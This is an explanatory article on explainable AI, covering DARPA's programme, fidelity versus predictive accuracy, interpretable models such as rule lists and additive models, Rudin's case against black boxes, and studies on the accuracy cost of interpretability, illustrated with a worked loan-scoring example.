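# Explainable AI: making black-box decisions understandable without losing accuracy

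## What a black-box model is and what explainable AI set out to do

Explainable AI is a group of methods meant to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to people. Such systems score loan applications, help doctors with diagnoses and estimate how likely a released prisoner is to be rearrested. Many are black-box models, meaning people cannot follow how they get from input to output. Explainable AI aims to make that process understandable, or at least to describe it correctly, without making the predictions worse. Researchers often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and in their survey of the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) found no general agreement on the exact technical meaning of either term.

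### How a model learns from examples

A model in this sense is a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case and returns an output, such as a score or a yes-or-no answer. Each fact the model uses is called a feature. For a loan, the features might be income, debt and payment history. For a photograph, they are usually the pixel values.

In machine learning nobody writes the function by hand. A bank would start from records of past loans, each with the borrower's features and a note of whether the borrower repaid. A learning program puts some starting numbers into the function, runs the past cases through it and measures how far the outputs are from what really happened. Then it adjusts the numbers to shrink that error, and repeats the process until further adjustment gains little. The simplest common form of function is a weighted sum:

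y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features, the k's are the weights the program has found, and a₀ is a baseline. A positive weight means more of the feature raises the output, and a large weight means the feature matters a lot (assuming the features use comparable units and are not correlated). A person can understand this model by reading its weights. A deep neural network feeds the results of many such sums into further layers of sums, with a non-linear step between layers. A large one has billions of weights, and looking at any one of them does not help a person understand the model.

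Predictive accuracy is how often, or how closely, a model's outputs match what turns out to be true. Developers measure it on records that they held back during training. If there are enough of these records, and if future cases resemble past ones, the model's error on these records is a good estimate of its error in use. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a model's track record is therefore enough to establish that it is reliable, even if nobody understands the model.

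One reason to want an explanation is that the conditions often fail. The population changes, or the model depends on an accidental pattern in the training data that is absent elsewhere, and a model that did very well in testing performs badly in use. Some researchers use explanation methods to look for such faults, although Huang and Grote also cite others who think that cleaning the data or detecting unfamiliar inputs is more efficient. The other reason concerns the decision subject, the person about whom the system makes a decision. Someone whom a bank has just refused learns little from hearing that the model is right 90% of the time, because their case may be among the 10% it gets wrong.

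An invented loan model makes this easier to discuss. All amounts are in thousands of euros:

score = 50 + (income − 30) − debt

Debt counts twice if the applicant has any missed payment on record. The bank approves a score of 45 or more. Our applicant has an income of 36, a debt of 8 and one missed payment, so the score is 50 + 6 − 16 = 40, and the bank refuses the loan. We compare this applicant with a reference applicant because "why was I refused?" usually means "why was I refused when others were not?" The reference applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 4 and no missed payment, so the score is 50 + 0 − 4 = 46, and the bank approves the loan.

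The formula deliberately makes the effect of a missed payment depend on the person's debt. A missed payment lowers our applicant's score by 8 points, but it would lower the score of a person with a debt of 2 by only 2 points, and wouldn't change the score of a person without debt. Real models contain many such interactions between features, and these are a large part of what makes explanation hard.

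### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and so hidden from outsiders. Deep neural networks are the usual example of the complicated kind. People can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two, so a model with far fewer than billions of weights can still be too complicated to follow.

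The loan model is a black box only because the bank keeps its formula secret. The formula is simple enough to work through by hand, but the applicant sees only a letter of refusal. The bank could fix this by printing the formula on the application form. A large neural network needs a different remedy, because publishing every weight would still leave most people unable to understand the decisions made about them. Many commercial systems are probably both secret and too complex to understand.

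COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, illustrates what secrecy can hide. Its calculation needs more than 130 items of information but does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 items is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant who cannot see how the items combine cannot tell whether a particular error changed the result.

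### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a four-year programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence from May 2017. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributes the problem of explaining AI partly to AI's success. It says that early expert systems, such as those of the 1970s, could list their inference steps as an explanation but were costly and brittle, and that the machine-learning methods that replaced them worked better but were harder to follow.

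The programme had two goals. One was to create new or modified learning techniques that would produce more explainable models while keeping predictive accuracy high. The other was to help people understand these systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define appropriate trust as a user knowing when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to. By that standard, an explanation fails if it makes people trust a bad system more, even if they like the explanation. Trust differs from trustworthiness, which is whether a system deserves to be relied on.

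DARPA had in mind an end user who depends on the system's output to do a job, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed the questions that such a user should be able to answer, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, and how to correct an error. A loan officer fits this description quite well, but a loan applicant does not, since the applicant does not manage the system and has no choice about relying on it.

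The presentation also contained a chart, now well known, that plots prediction accuracy on the vertical axis against explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning is at the top left, accurate but hard to explain. Decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions, are at the bottom right. Other techniques, such as random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote), lie in between, with accuracy falling as explainability rises. DARPA marked the explainability scale as "notional", and Rudin points out that the chart was not generated from data and that neither axis has units. The chart illustrates a belief, which the call for proposals stated firmly as an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Three years later Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" such a tension, and Rudin denies that it holds in general.

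DARPA wanted to push the whole slope outwards, and it envisaged three strategies:

- Interpretable models: use a model simple enough in form that people can read how it reaches each output.
- Model induction: leave the black-box model alone, feed it many inputs, observe the outputs and build a simpler model that approximates its behaviour.
- Deep explanation: change a neural network or its training so that it learns features that people can recognise, or so that it produces an explanation along with its output.

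Much of the later debate is about whether to use model induction or an interpretable model. Model induction yields a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Such a method often only needs to query the model, so it works on secret models as well as complicated ones, and it doesn't reduce predictive accuracy because it leaves the model unchanged. An interpretable model is its own explanation, but the developer has to restrict which functions the model can use, which may be a drawback.

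Eleven teams worked on explainable systems, and Gunning had told bidders to expect about $800,000 to $2 million a year per team. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan called for people to do a task under several conditions: with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a standard system that could not produce explanations. The teams were to measure whether users were satisfied, could predict the system's behaviour, did the task better, and trusted the system when they should.

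About 12,700 people took part in the studies. A researcher guided around 1,900 of them, and the rest worked on their own, for instance through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Turek, who took over as programme manager in 2019, reported in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were more useful when the system was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users perform worse. These results fell short of the programme's second goal. It is easy to get users to prefer explanations, but that preference does not show that they make better decisions with them.

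Guided Zoom, one of the programme's techniques, checks whether the parts of a picture that led a network to its classification match the evidence the network used in training. If they do not match, the technique can correct the classification. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are evidence that explanation methods can improve accuracy, which the chart gives no reason to expect. But the network itself was still a black box, and the results do not show how well an interpretable model would have done on the same pictures.

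DARPA's own assessment was mixed. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the four years and concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, much as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They found that explainability improved performance in some cases and thought this might be because training a system to explain itself gives it extra information to learn from, but they did not expect it to happen everywhere. The psychology team described how explanation works but could not produce the computational model of it that DARPA had originally asked for. DARPA had also planned to test every team on a common set of problems, but the program instead used a variety of approaches in different domains. Measuring whether an explanation works remained an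 open problem.

### Predictive accuracy and fidelity

Part of the difficulty in measuring explanations is that "accurate" can mean two things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards, tried to separate them in 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed these principles for systems that need to be explainable:

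- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the way the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

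The "explanation" principle is very weak by itself. A system can satisfy it with an account that is wrong or that nobody understands, which is why the other principles are needed. The "knowledge limits" principle is easy to overlook. Suppose that all the bank's past borrowers earned between 15 and 90. The formula would still give someone who earns 400 a score of 420 minus their debt, although the bank has no evidence about such people. Under this principle, the system should flag the case instead of scoring it.

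Explanation accuracy is close to what most researchers call fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. It is independent of predictive accuracy, which is how closely the model's outputs match real outcomes. A common way to measure fidelity is to count how often the explanation leads to the same output as the model. Suppose somebody explains the loan model with the rule that the bank refuses people with a missed payment and approves everyone else. Here are five applicants. The last column is invented, because a real bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

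| | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Score | Bank's decision | Decision according to the rule | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant | 36 | 8 | yes | 40 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Reference applicant | 30 | 4 | no | 46 | approve | approve | yes |
| Third applicant | 45 | 6 | yes | 53 | approve | refuse | yes |
| Fourth applicant | 28 | 5 | no | 43 | refuse | approve | no |
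| Fifth applicant | 40 | 5 | no | 55 | approve | approve | yes |

The model is right about four people out of five, so its predictive accuracy is 80%. The rule agrees with the model on three out of five, so its fidelity is 60%. Improving one does not improve the other. The rule matches the model's wrong prediction for our applicant but misrepresents its correct prediction for the third applicant.

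Even a simple model that matches a black box on every output may not use the same inputs. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through these correlations. Outsiders cannot check this directly because the formula is secret, and a model that closely imitates the scores cannot show whether COMPAS uses race.

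Rudin goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model completely would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell. This is a strong argument against any simple stand-in for a whole model, but it has less force against a narrow statement about one case. "Without the missed payment, the score would have been 48" is exactly true of our applicant and reveals very little of the formula. However, it leaves out other facts, for example that with a debt of 5 the bank would have approved the loan despite the missed payment.

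Phillips and colleagues accept that their principles can conflict in this way. A detailed explanation can be accurate but useless to a layperson, who may find a shorter, incomplete one clearer. They let the balance depend on who is asking and why.

### What an explanation is for

For decision subjects, the "why" comes in at least three varieties, which Huang and Grote separate as justification, recourse and contestability.

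Justification concerns whether the model should be used at all, across the whole population it will assess. That depends on whether doubling the debt after one missed payment helps predict who repays, whether doing so is fair, and whether the model is predicting the right thing. Health costs, for example, turned out to be a poor prediction target when the aim was to identify health needs. Ordinary applicants cannot be expected to run these tests. The developers and the bank must produce the evidence, and the public is entitled to an assurance that competent people have checked it.

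Recourse means the steps a decision subject can take to get a better decision next time. In this cooperative setting, the applicant assumes that the refusal was proper and the bank's advice is sincere, and wants to know what to change before applying again. Our applicant might pay off part of the debt.

Contesting means challenging a decision already made as wrong and asking the bank to overturn it. The setting becomes adversarial, and the burden of finding the error moves to the applicant. Suppose the applicant never missed the payment and a clerk entered it in the wrong file. The correct score is then 50 + 6 − 8 = 48, and the bank should have approved the loan. Advice to pay off debt would harm the applicant, who would spend money to get around somebody else's mistake. Huang and Grote require the applicant's information to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review,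 not to prove the case outright. A bank statement showing the payment would presumably be enough.

Researchers have put far more work into recourse than into contesting decisions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) suggests several reasons: the law on contesting differs between jurisdictions, technical researchers may be uncomfortable with legal concepts, and decision makers have little incentive to give people evidence against their own decisions. The last seems the hardest to fix. A bank can tell an applicant to reduce a debt without losing anything, but it may lose a good deal if it helps the applicant discover that its records are unreliable.

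These purposes partly overlap. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which deals with AI in the public sector, argues that explanations let people judge both a single decision and the use of the system as a whole, and that a group can contest the system where an individual has no case. Suppose our applicant did miss the payment, so the bank applied its formula correctly. If the applicant still thinks it unfair to double a debt over one late payment, the complaint is about the formula, and it makes sense to bring it with other applicants, against the bank rather than the officer who signed the letter.

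## Models people can read, and what they cost in accuracy

Publishing the bank's formula helps applicants only if people can read it, so a bank that wants to be open with them also needs an interpretable model. On tabular data such as loan records, an interpretable model usually loses little accuracy and sometimes none, despite the common objection that such models predict worse. The loss can be large on images and text.

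### Trees, rule lists and point scores

In a decision tree, the answer to each yes-or-no question determines the next question, until the case reaches an end point that holds the output. A tree for the bank might start with "Is the income at least 35?" A rule list is even simpler. It is an ordered list of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits the case determines the output. A tree or list is sparse if it has few questions or rules.

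Older learning programs grow trees greedily. They pick the question that best separates good borrowers from bad ones, do the same within each of the two groups, and later prune the branches that don't help. This is fast, but the best question at the first step can lead to a poor tree overall. Rudin warns that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. The alternative is to search for the best whole model, which means minimising

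share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size is the number of rules or end points, and λ is the accuracy a developer would give up to make the model one rule shorter. Suppose a list with one rule gets 20% of past borrowers wrong and a list with four rules gets 18.5% wrong. With λ = 0.01, the totals of error plus λ times size are 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 and 0.185 + 0.04 = 0.225, so the short list is the better choice. With λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.201 and 0.189, so the long list is better.

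This search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous even for a fairly small table. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program Rudin helped develop, uses theorems to rule out huge groups of lists without examining them. On records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, it found the provably best list in under a minute.

Scoring systems give a case a few whole-number points and add them up. People have made them by hand since at least 1928, and doctors use hundreds of them. A learning program can now choose the items and the points. In one such system for released prisoners, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and the other items concern prior arrests. Someone released at 22 with no prior arrests scores 1, which corresponds to a 50% risk of arrest within three years. Someone released at 45 with the same record scores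 −1, which corresponds to an 11.9% risk. Anyone can check this arithmetic and question whether age should count for so much.

### Additive models

The weighted sum from the loan example assumes that every extra thousand euros of income has the same effect. A generalised additive model drops this assumption and gives each feature a curve of its own:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome and β₀ is a baseline. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which adding makes sense. It leaves an amount of money unchanged and turns the probability of a yes-or-no outcome into log-odds. The curves can have any shape, and a reader can plot each one to see what a given income or debt contributes.

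What the model cannot express is an interaction between features, such as the one between debt and missed payments in the bank's formula. If m is 1 for an applicant with a missed payment and 0 for everyone else, the formula is

score = 50 + (income − 30) − debt − debt × m

In an additive model, a missed payment changes everyone's score by the same amount, f(1) − f(0), so no set of separate curves can reproduce a penalty that grows with debt. Suppose applicants have debts of either 2 or 8, half of each group has missed a payment, and income is unrelated to both. The additive model with the smallest squared error then subtracts 5 points for a missed payment, halfway between the true penalties of 2 and 8, and its scores are off by 1.5 points in all four groups. This error can change decisions. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 2 and a missed payment has a true score of 46, which is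 enough for the loan, but the additive model gives 44.5, which is too low.

The remedy is to add terms that depend on two features at once:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum covers only the pairs that the developer or the learning program selects. Matching the loan model exactly requires only one pair term, −debt × m. Our applicant scores 50 + 6 − 8 − 8 = 40, as before.

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used method for fitting such models. It relies on boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left. It works roughly like this:

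1. Start from the average outcome.
2. Take one feature, grow a very small tree on that feature alone to predict the remaining errors, and add a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve.
3. Go on to the next feature, and cycle through all of them many times. The trees for each feature add up to a single curve made of steps.
4. Check how much each pair of features would reduce the errors that are left, add the most useful pairs, and fit their terms with small trees too.

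*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes FAST, the procedure that selects pairs of features, as greedy, meaning that it adds the pairs one at a time. In the example with four groups, the errors after step 3 are −1.5 for applicants with both high debt and a missed payment, −1.5 for those with neither, and +1.5 for those with only one. These errors cancel out for any single feature, so another tree on debt alone would not reduce them. A tree that uses both debt and missed payments removes them completely.

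How much the pairs matter depends on the data. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) fitted explainable boosting machines to bicycle rental records, and adding pairs cut the typical error from 99.8 to 49.4. The time of day has a different effect on working days, when people commute, than on days off, when rentals peak around midday. On health survey data about diabetes, pairs raised a similar method's AUC only from 0.829 to 0.832. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it.

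Pairs also make the model harder to read because a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature, as *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out. The last 8 points our applicant loses belong jointly to the debt and the missed payment. The paper proposes giving a feature several curves and stating when each applies. The bank would have one curve for debt without a missed payment and a steeper one for debt with a missed payment. On the bicycle data, this closed 83% of the accuracy gap between a model without pairs and one with them. In a user study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from the heatmaps usually used to display pairs.

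Even a fully readable model can mislead people about the world. The bank could rewrite its formula so that a missed payment subtracts 4 points by itself and the pair contributes −(debt − 4) × m. Every score would stay the same, but a reader would see a fixed penalty that wasn't there before. Conventions can settle this, such as requiring every term to average zero. Correlated features are a harder problem. Zhang and colleagues took an artificial dataset from earlier work, in which the direct causes of the outcome are known, and replaced one of those causes with a feature that closely tracks it. The error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, so a developer who didn't know the true causes could easily have picked the wrong model and drawn false conclusions about what matters.

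The features a model uses must also make sense to people. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. The rule is simple, but the applicant has no idea what it means. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two public datasets, then took the ten features most useful for prediction and kept the five that people understood best. Models using only these features still classified well.

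### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program learned readable rules from the same records, and one rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

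The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die matched the records, even though doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that care.

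Testing on held-out records would not have caught this, because the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care, and the predictions about them were right. The model predicted who would die under the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had learned from the same records and nobody could tell what other patterns like this it had picked up.

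In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to the pneumonia data. It was about as accurate as the black-box models they tried. The asthma effect appeared again, but now as a term that a doctor could inspect and remove. Removing it does not fully solve the problem, because a related feature, such as a record of asthma medicine, could have the same misleading effect. The method also depends on a reader who knows enough about asthma to recognize the effect as wrong. A similar error about something less familiar could stay in a readable model for years.

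### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She considers post-hoc explanations unfaithful and black boxes mostly unnecessary. She finds that complex models and much simpler ones often don't differ significantly in accuracy when the data is properly prepared and the features are meaningful, such as age and debt.

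She also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model notice problems in the data. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included accounts of cables from the 1890s. When the data were held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements, and the most accurate models in the end were sparse. It is hard to know how far this generalises, because it is one group's experience and no rival group worked on the same records with black boxes.

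Rudin's most famous example is a list of three rules that CORELS found in the Broward County data:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

On this data, the list's rates of correct predictions and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in the Loomis case, allowed judges to consider at sentencing. The list is also easy to criticise, since a defence lawyer reading it could quickly see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those who have never committed an offence.

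The comparison with COMPAS is good evidence that secrecy did not improve accuracy, but much weaker evidence about whether complexity does. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it. Her more relevant observation on complexity is that standard machine-learning tools and interpretable ones are about equally accurate at predicting reoffending, across many definitions of it and many types of crime.

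Rudin's explanation for why black boxes are popular even when simple models do so well is partly commercial. A company can sell licences for a secret formula with 130 inputs, but would struggle to sell three short rules. The company also doesn't suffer the harm when a wrong score leads to a longer prison sentence. She therefore suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since a careful developer would want to know that anyway.

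The opposing case is that interpretable models are a restricted set of functions, and the best function in a restricted set can never beat the best one in a larger set that contains it. If the real pattern is complicated and there is enough data to learn it, the flexible model should be more accurate. With limited data, though, a learning program may not find the best function in the larger set, and a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the training data that a simple one is too rigid to fit. According to Rossberg and colleagues, opponents of the trade-off accept the theory but deny that the trade-off shows up much in practice, largely because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability.

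The lack of that measure explains much of the disagreement. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that making a model sparser almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, particularly when it is already very small. But they deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which they define as obeying constraints that help people in a given domain understand the model. Someone who takes "interpretable" to mean three rules will therefore find a loss of accuracy more often than someone who also accepts an additive model with fifty curves and a dozen pairwise terms, though the larger model takes an afternoon to read. Rudin, Chen and colleagues also limit the demand for interpretability to cases where it matters, and think black boxes are probably fine for advertising and for outputs that a person can easily check and correct.

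### Many equally accurate models

A simple model is more likely to match a complex one when many models are about equally accurate, which is usually the case. For example, loan repayment depends on illness, divorce and layoffs, which are not in the bank's records. This limits how accurate any model can be, and quite different kinds of models can get close to that limit. Limited test data also makes it hard to tell which model is better. If a model predicts correctly for 80% of 1,000 held-out borrowers, that figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the bank can't confidently rank it against a model that scores 81%.

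The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models whose error is close to the minimum. Rudin and colleagues cite a result by Semenova and others that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain interpretable models. The intuition is that a simple model often resembles many complicated ones, so if a large and varied collection of complicated models does well, one of the simple ones probably does too. This isn't guaranteed for any particular dataset, so the bank still has to search for a simple model that does well on its own data.

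The Rashomon effect has a drawback for the people in the data. Equally accurate models can give the same person different outcomes, which is called predictive multiplicity. In the loan example, the bank's formula was right about four of the five applicants. Another possible rule approves anyone with an income of at least 35.

| | Income | Bank's decision | Decision with the income rule | Would repay |
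|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant | 36 | refuse | approve | yes |
| Reference applicant | 30 | approve | refuse | yes |
| Third applicant | 45 | approve | approve | yes |
| Fourth applicant | 28 | refuse | refuse | no |
| Fifth applicant | 40 | approve | approve | yes |

The income rule is also right about four people out of five, but it approves our applicant and refuses the reference applicant, the reverse of the other model's decisions. (A cut-off of 30 would be right about all five, but five cases prove little.) When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree on cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For two models with 20% error rates, the maximum is 40%, which these two models reach. For two models that are 95% accurate, it is 10%.

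Predictive multiplicity weakens a common defence of automated decisions. The bank cannot tell our applicant that accuracy required the refusal, because an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Something other than accuracy decided the outcome, perhaps the order in which a developer tried things, and this may give the person affected grounds for a challenge. The bank can also choose among its equally accurate models for other reasons, such as which one people can read or which one treats groups more equally. Multiplicity limits what an explanation of the refusal can show, because "Your debt counted double" accurately describes the model the bank happened to choose, but the data could have supported another.

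### What the comparisons found

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work published more than 15 years earlier by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. This supports starting with a simple model, although the lost predictive power may matter a lot to a bank with a million customers.

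Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues questioned the explainability side of the trade-off in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). On two public policy problems, they measured explainability by what people could do with a model, such as anticipate its output or identify its most important feature. They found no direct trade-off with accuracy. People understood black boxes with explanations attached about as well as the supposedly interpretable models, and extra information about a model sometimes confused them. A model that is readable in principle may therefore not help the people who have to read it.

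*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of additive models. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. To make the comparison fair, Kruschel and colleagues searched extensively for each method's best settings, which took 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. This refutes the claim that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but because the conclusion rules out only a strict trade-off, a black box may still have been the most accurate model on some of the datasets.

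Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran a much larger study, with sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. It included no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy interpretable models give up. In the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did best, and plain linear models were near the bottom. A comparison that uses linear regression to represent all interpretable models will therefore tend to exaggerate the loss of accuracy on such tasks. In the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, most methods overlapped and no stable ranking emerged. Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for the sparsest model take considerably longer to train.

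*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports macro F1 scores for both kinds of model on seven tabular datasets. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare and common outcomes equally. The black box is XGBoost, a popular program that boosts decision trees without limiting how many features each tree may use.

| Data | Better of logistic regression and decision tree | XGBoost | Difference |
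|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Income | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest type | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Hand gestures | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

XGBoost is the most accurate model on every dataset, but its lead on credit risk is so small that few applicants would notice the difference. The simple models do badly on the gesture data because, although it is formatted as a table, its features are measurements of movement that mean little individually. The comparison leaves out additive models, which might have narrowed some of the gaps.

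Elhadri and colleagues narrowed the accuracy gaps in another way. They trained a neural network, split its internal signals into many components, and used simple rules to describe when each component is active. The model scores 0.634 on gestures, nearly level with XGBoost. They call it fully interpretable, but that seems overstated, because a decision about forest type involves 115 active components on average, and they concede that the rules were added afterward and don't cover every component.

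Black boxes have also improved. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once, on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. A bank can then give it the records of past borrowers and a new applicant, and the network makes a prediction in one pass, without adjusting its weights. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), Baesens, Goethals and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their advantage was largest when there were few records or few defaults. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets and XGBoost averaged 0.828. Both are black boxes, so this comparison shows only how much higher an interpretable model must now score to match a black box.

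These models are also harder to interpret than their predecessors. A bank that used one would have a general-purpose network and its customers' confidential records, but no loan formula to publish. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes its analysis of how such a network computes its predictions as the first. The recognisable structure it found is encouraging, but a loan officer could not use it to explain a decision.

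On large tables, the new models may have no advantage. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine other models on a test set of 88,413 people. The interpretable model and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440. Statistical tests showed that the interpretable model was not worse than any of the others by more than a small margin fixed in advance. It took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for everyone in the test set, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. These results fit the pattern in the credit study. Training on artificial tables probably helps most when a bank or hospital has few records of its own.

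The heart study also contains a sign of predictive multiplicity. The interpretable model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based black boxes, but at only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. Models with nearly identical overall scores were evidently assessing many individuals differently, although the correlation doesn't show how many people would get a different result.

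### A cost that can be proved

All of this evidence comes from particular datasets, and a better interpretable model might close any gap. For clustering, however, mathematicians have proved that some loss of quality is unavoidable if the model is to be readable. Clustering means sorting cases into groups without known outcomes to learn from, as when a bank sorts its customers into five types.

The version called k-medians chooses k centres to minimise the total distance from each customer to the nearest centre, where distance is the sum of the differences in every feature. The best groups can have boundaries that depend on all the features at once. An explainable clustering instead comes from a decision tree with k end points, one for each group, where every question compares a single feature with a threshold, such as "Is the debt above 6?" The "price of explainability" is the worst-case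 ratio between the total distance in the best explainable clustering and the total distance in the best clustering of any kind.

Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians this price is at most

1 + H(k−1), where H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1)

For five groups, H(4) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08, and the bound is about 3.08. If the best clustering has a total distance of 100, an explainable one always exists with a total of at most about 308.

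The proof analyses a simple procedure that starts with the best unrestricted clustering and makes random cuts between centres until every centre is alone. Suppose a customer is a short distance d from the right centre, and the other four centres are all a much larger distance D away, each in a different direction. A random cut separates the customer from a given centre with a probability proportional to the distance between them, so the chance that the first cut removes the right centre is about d/(4D). If it removes a distant centre instead, the chance at the next cut is about d/(3D), then d/(2D), and finally d/D. Losing the right centre at any of these cuts adds about D to the customer's distance. The expected extra distance is D × (d/(4D) + d/(3D) + d/(2D) + d/D), which equals d × H(4) and does not depend on D. Adding the original d gives 3.08 × d. The hard part was proving that no other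 arrangement of centres is worse than this one.

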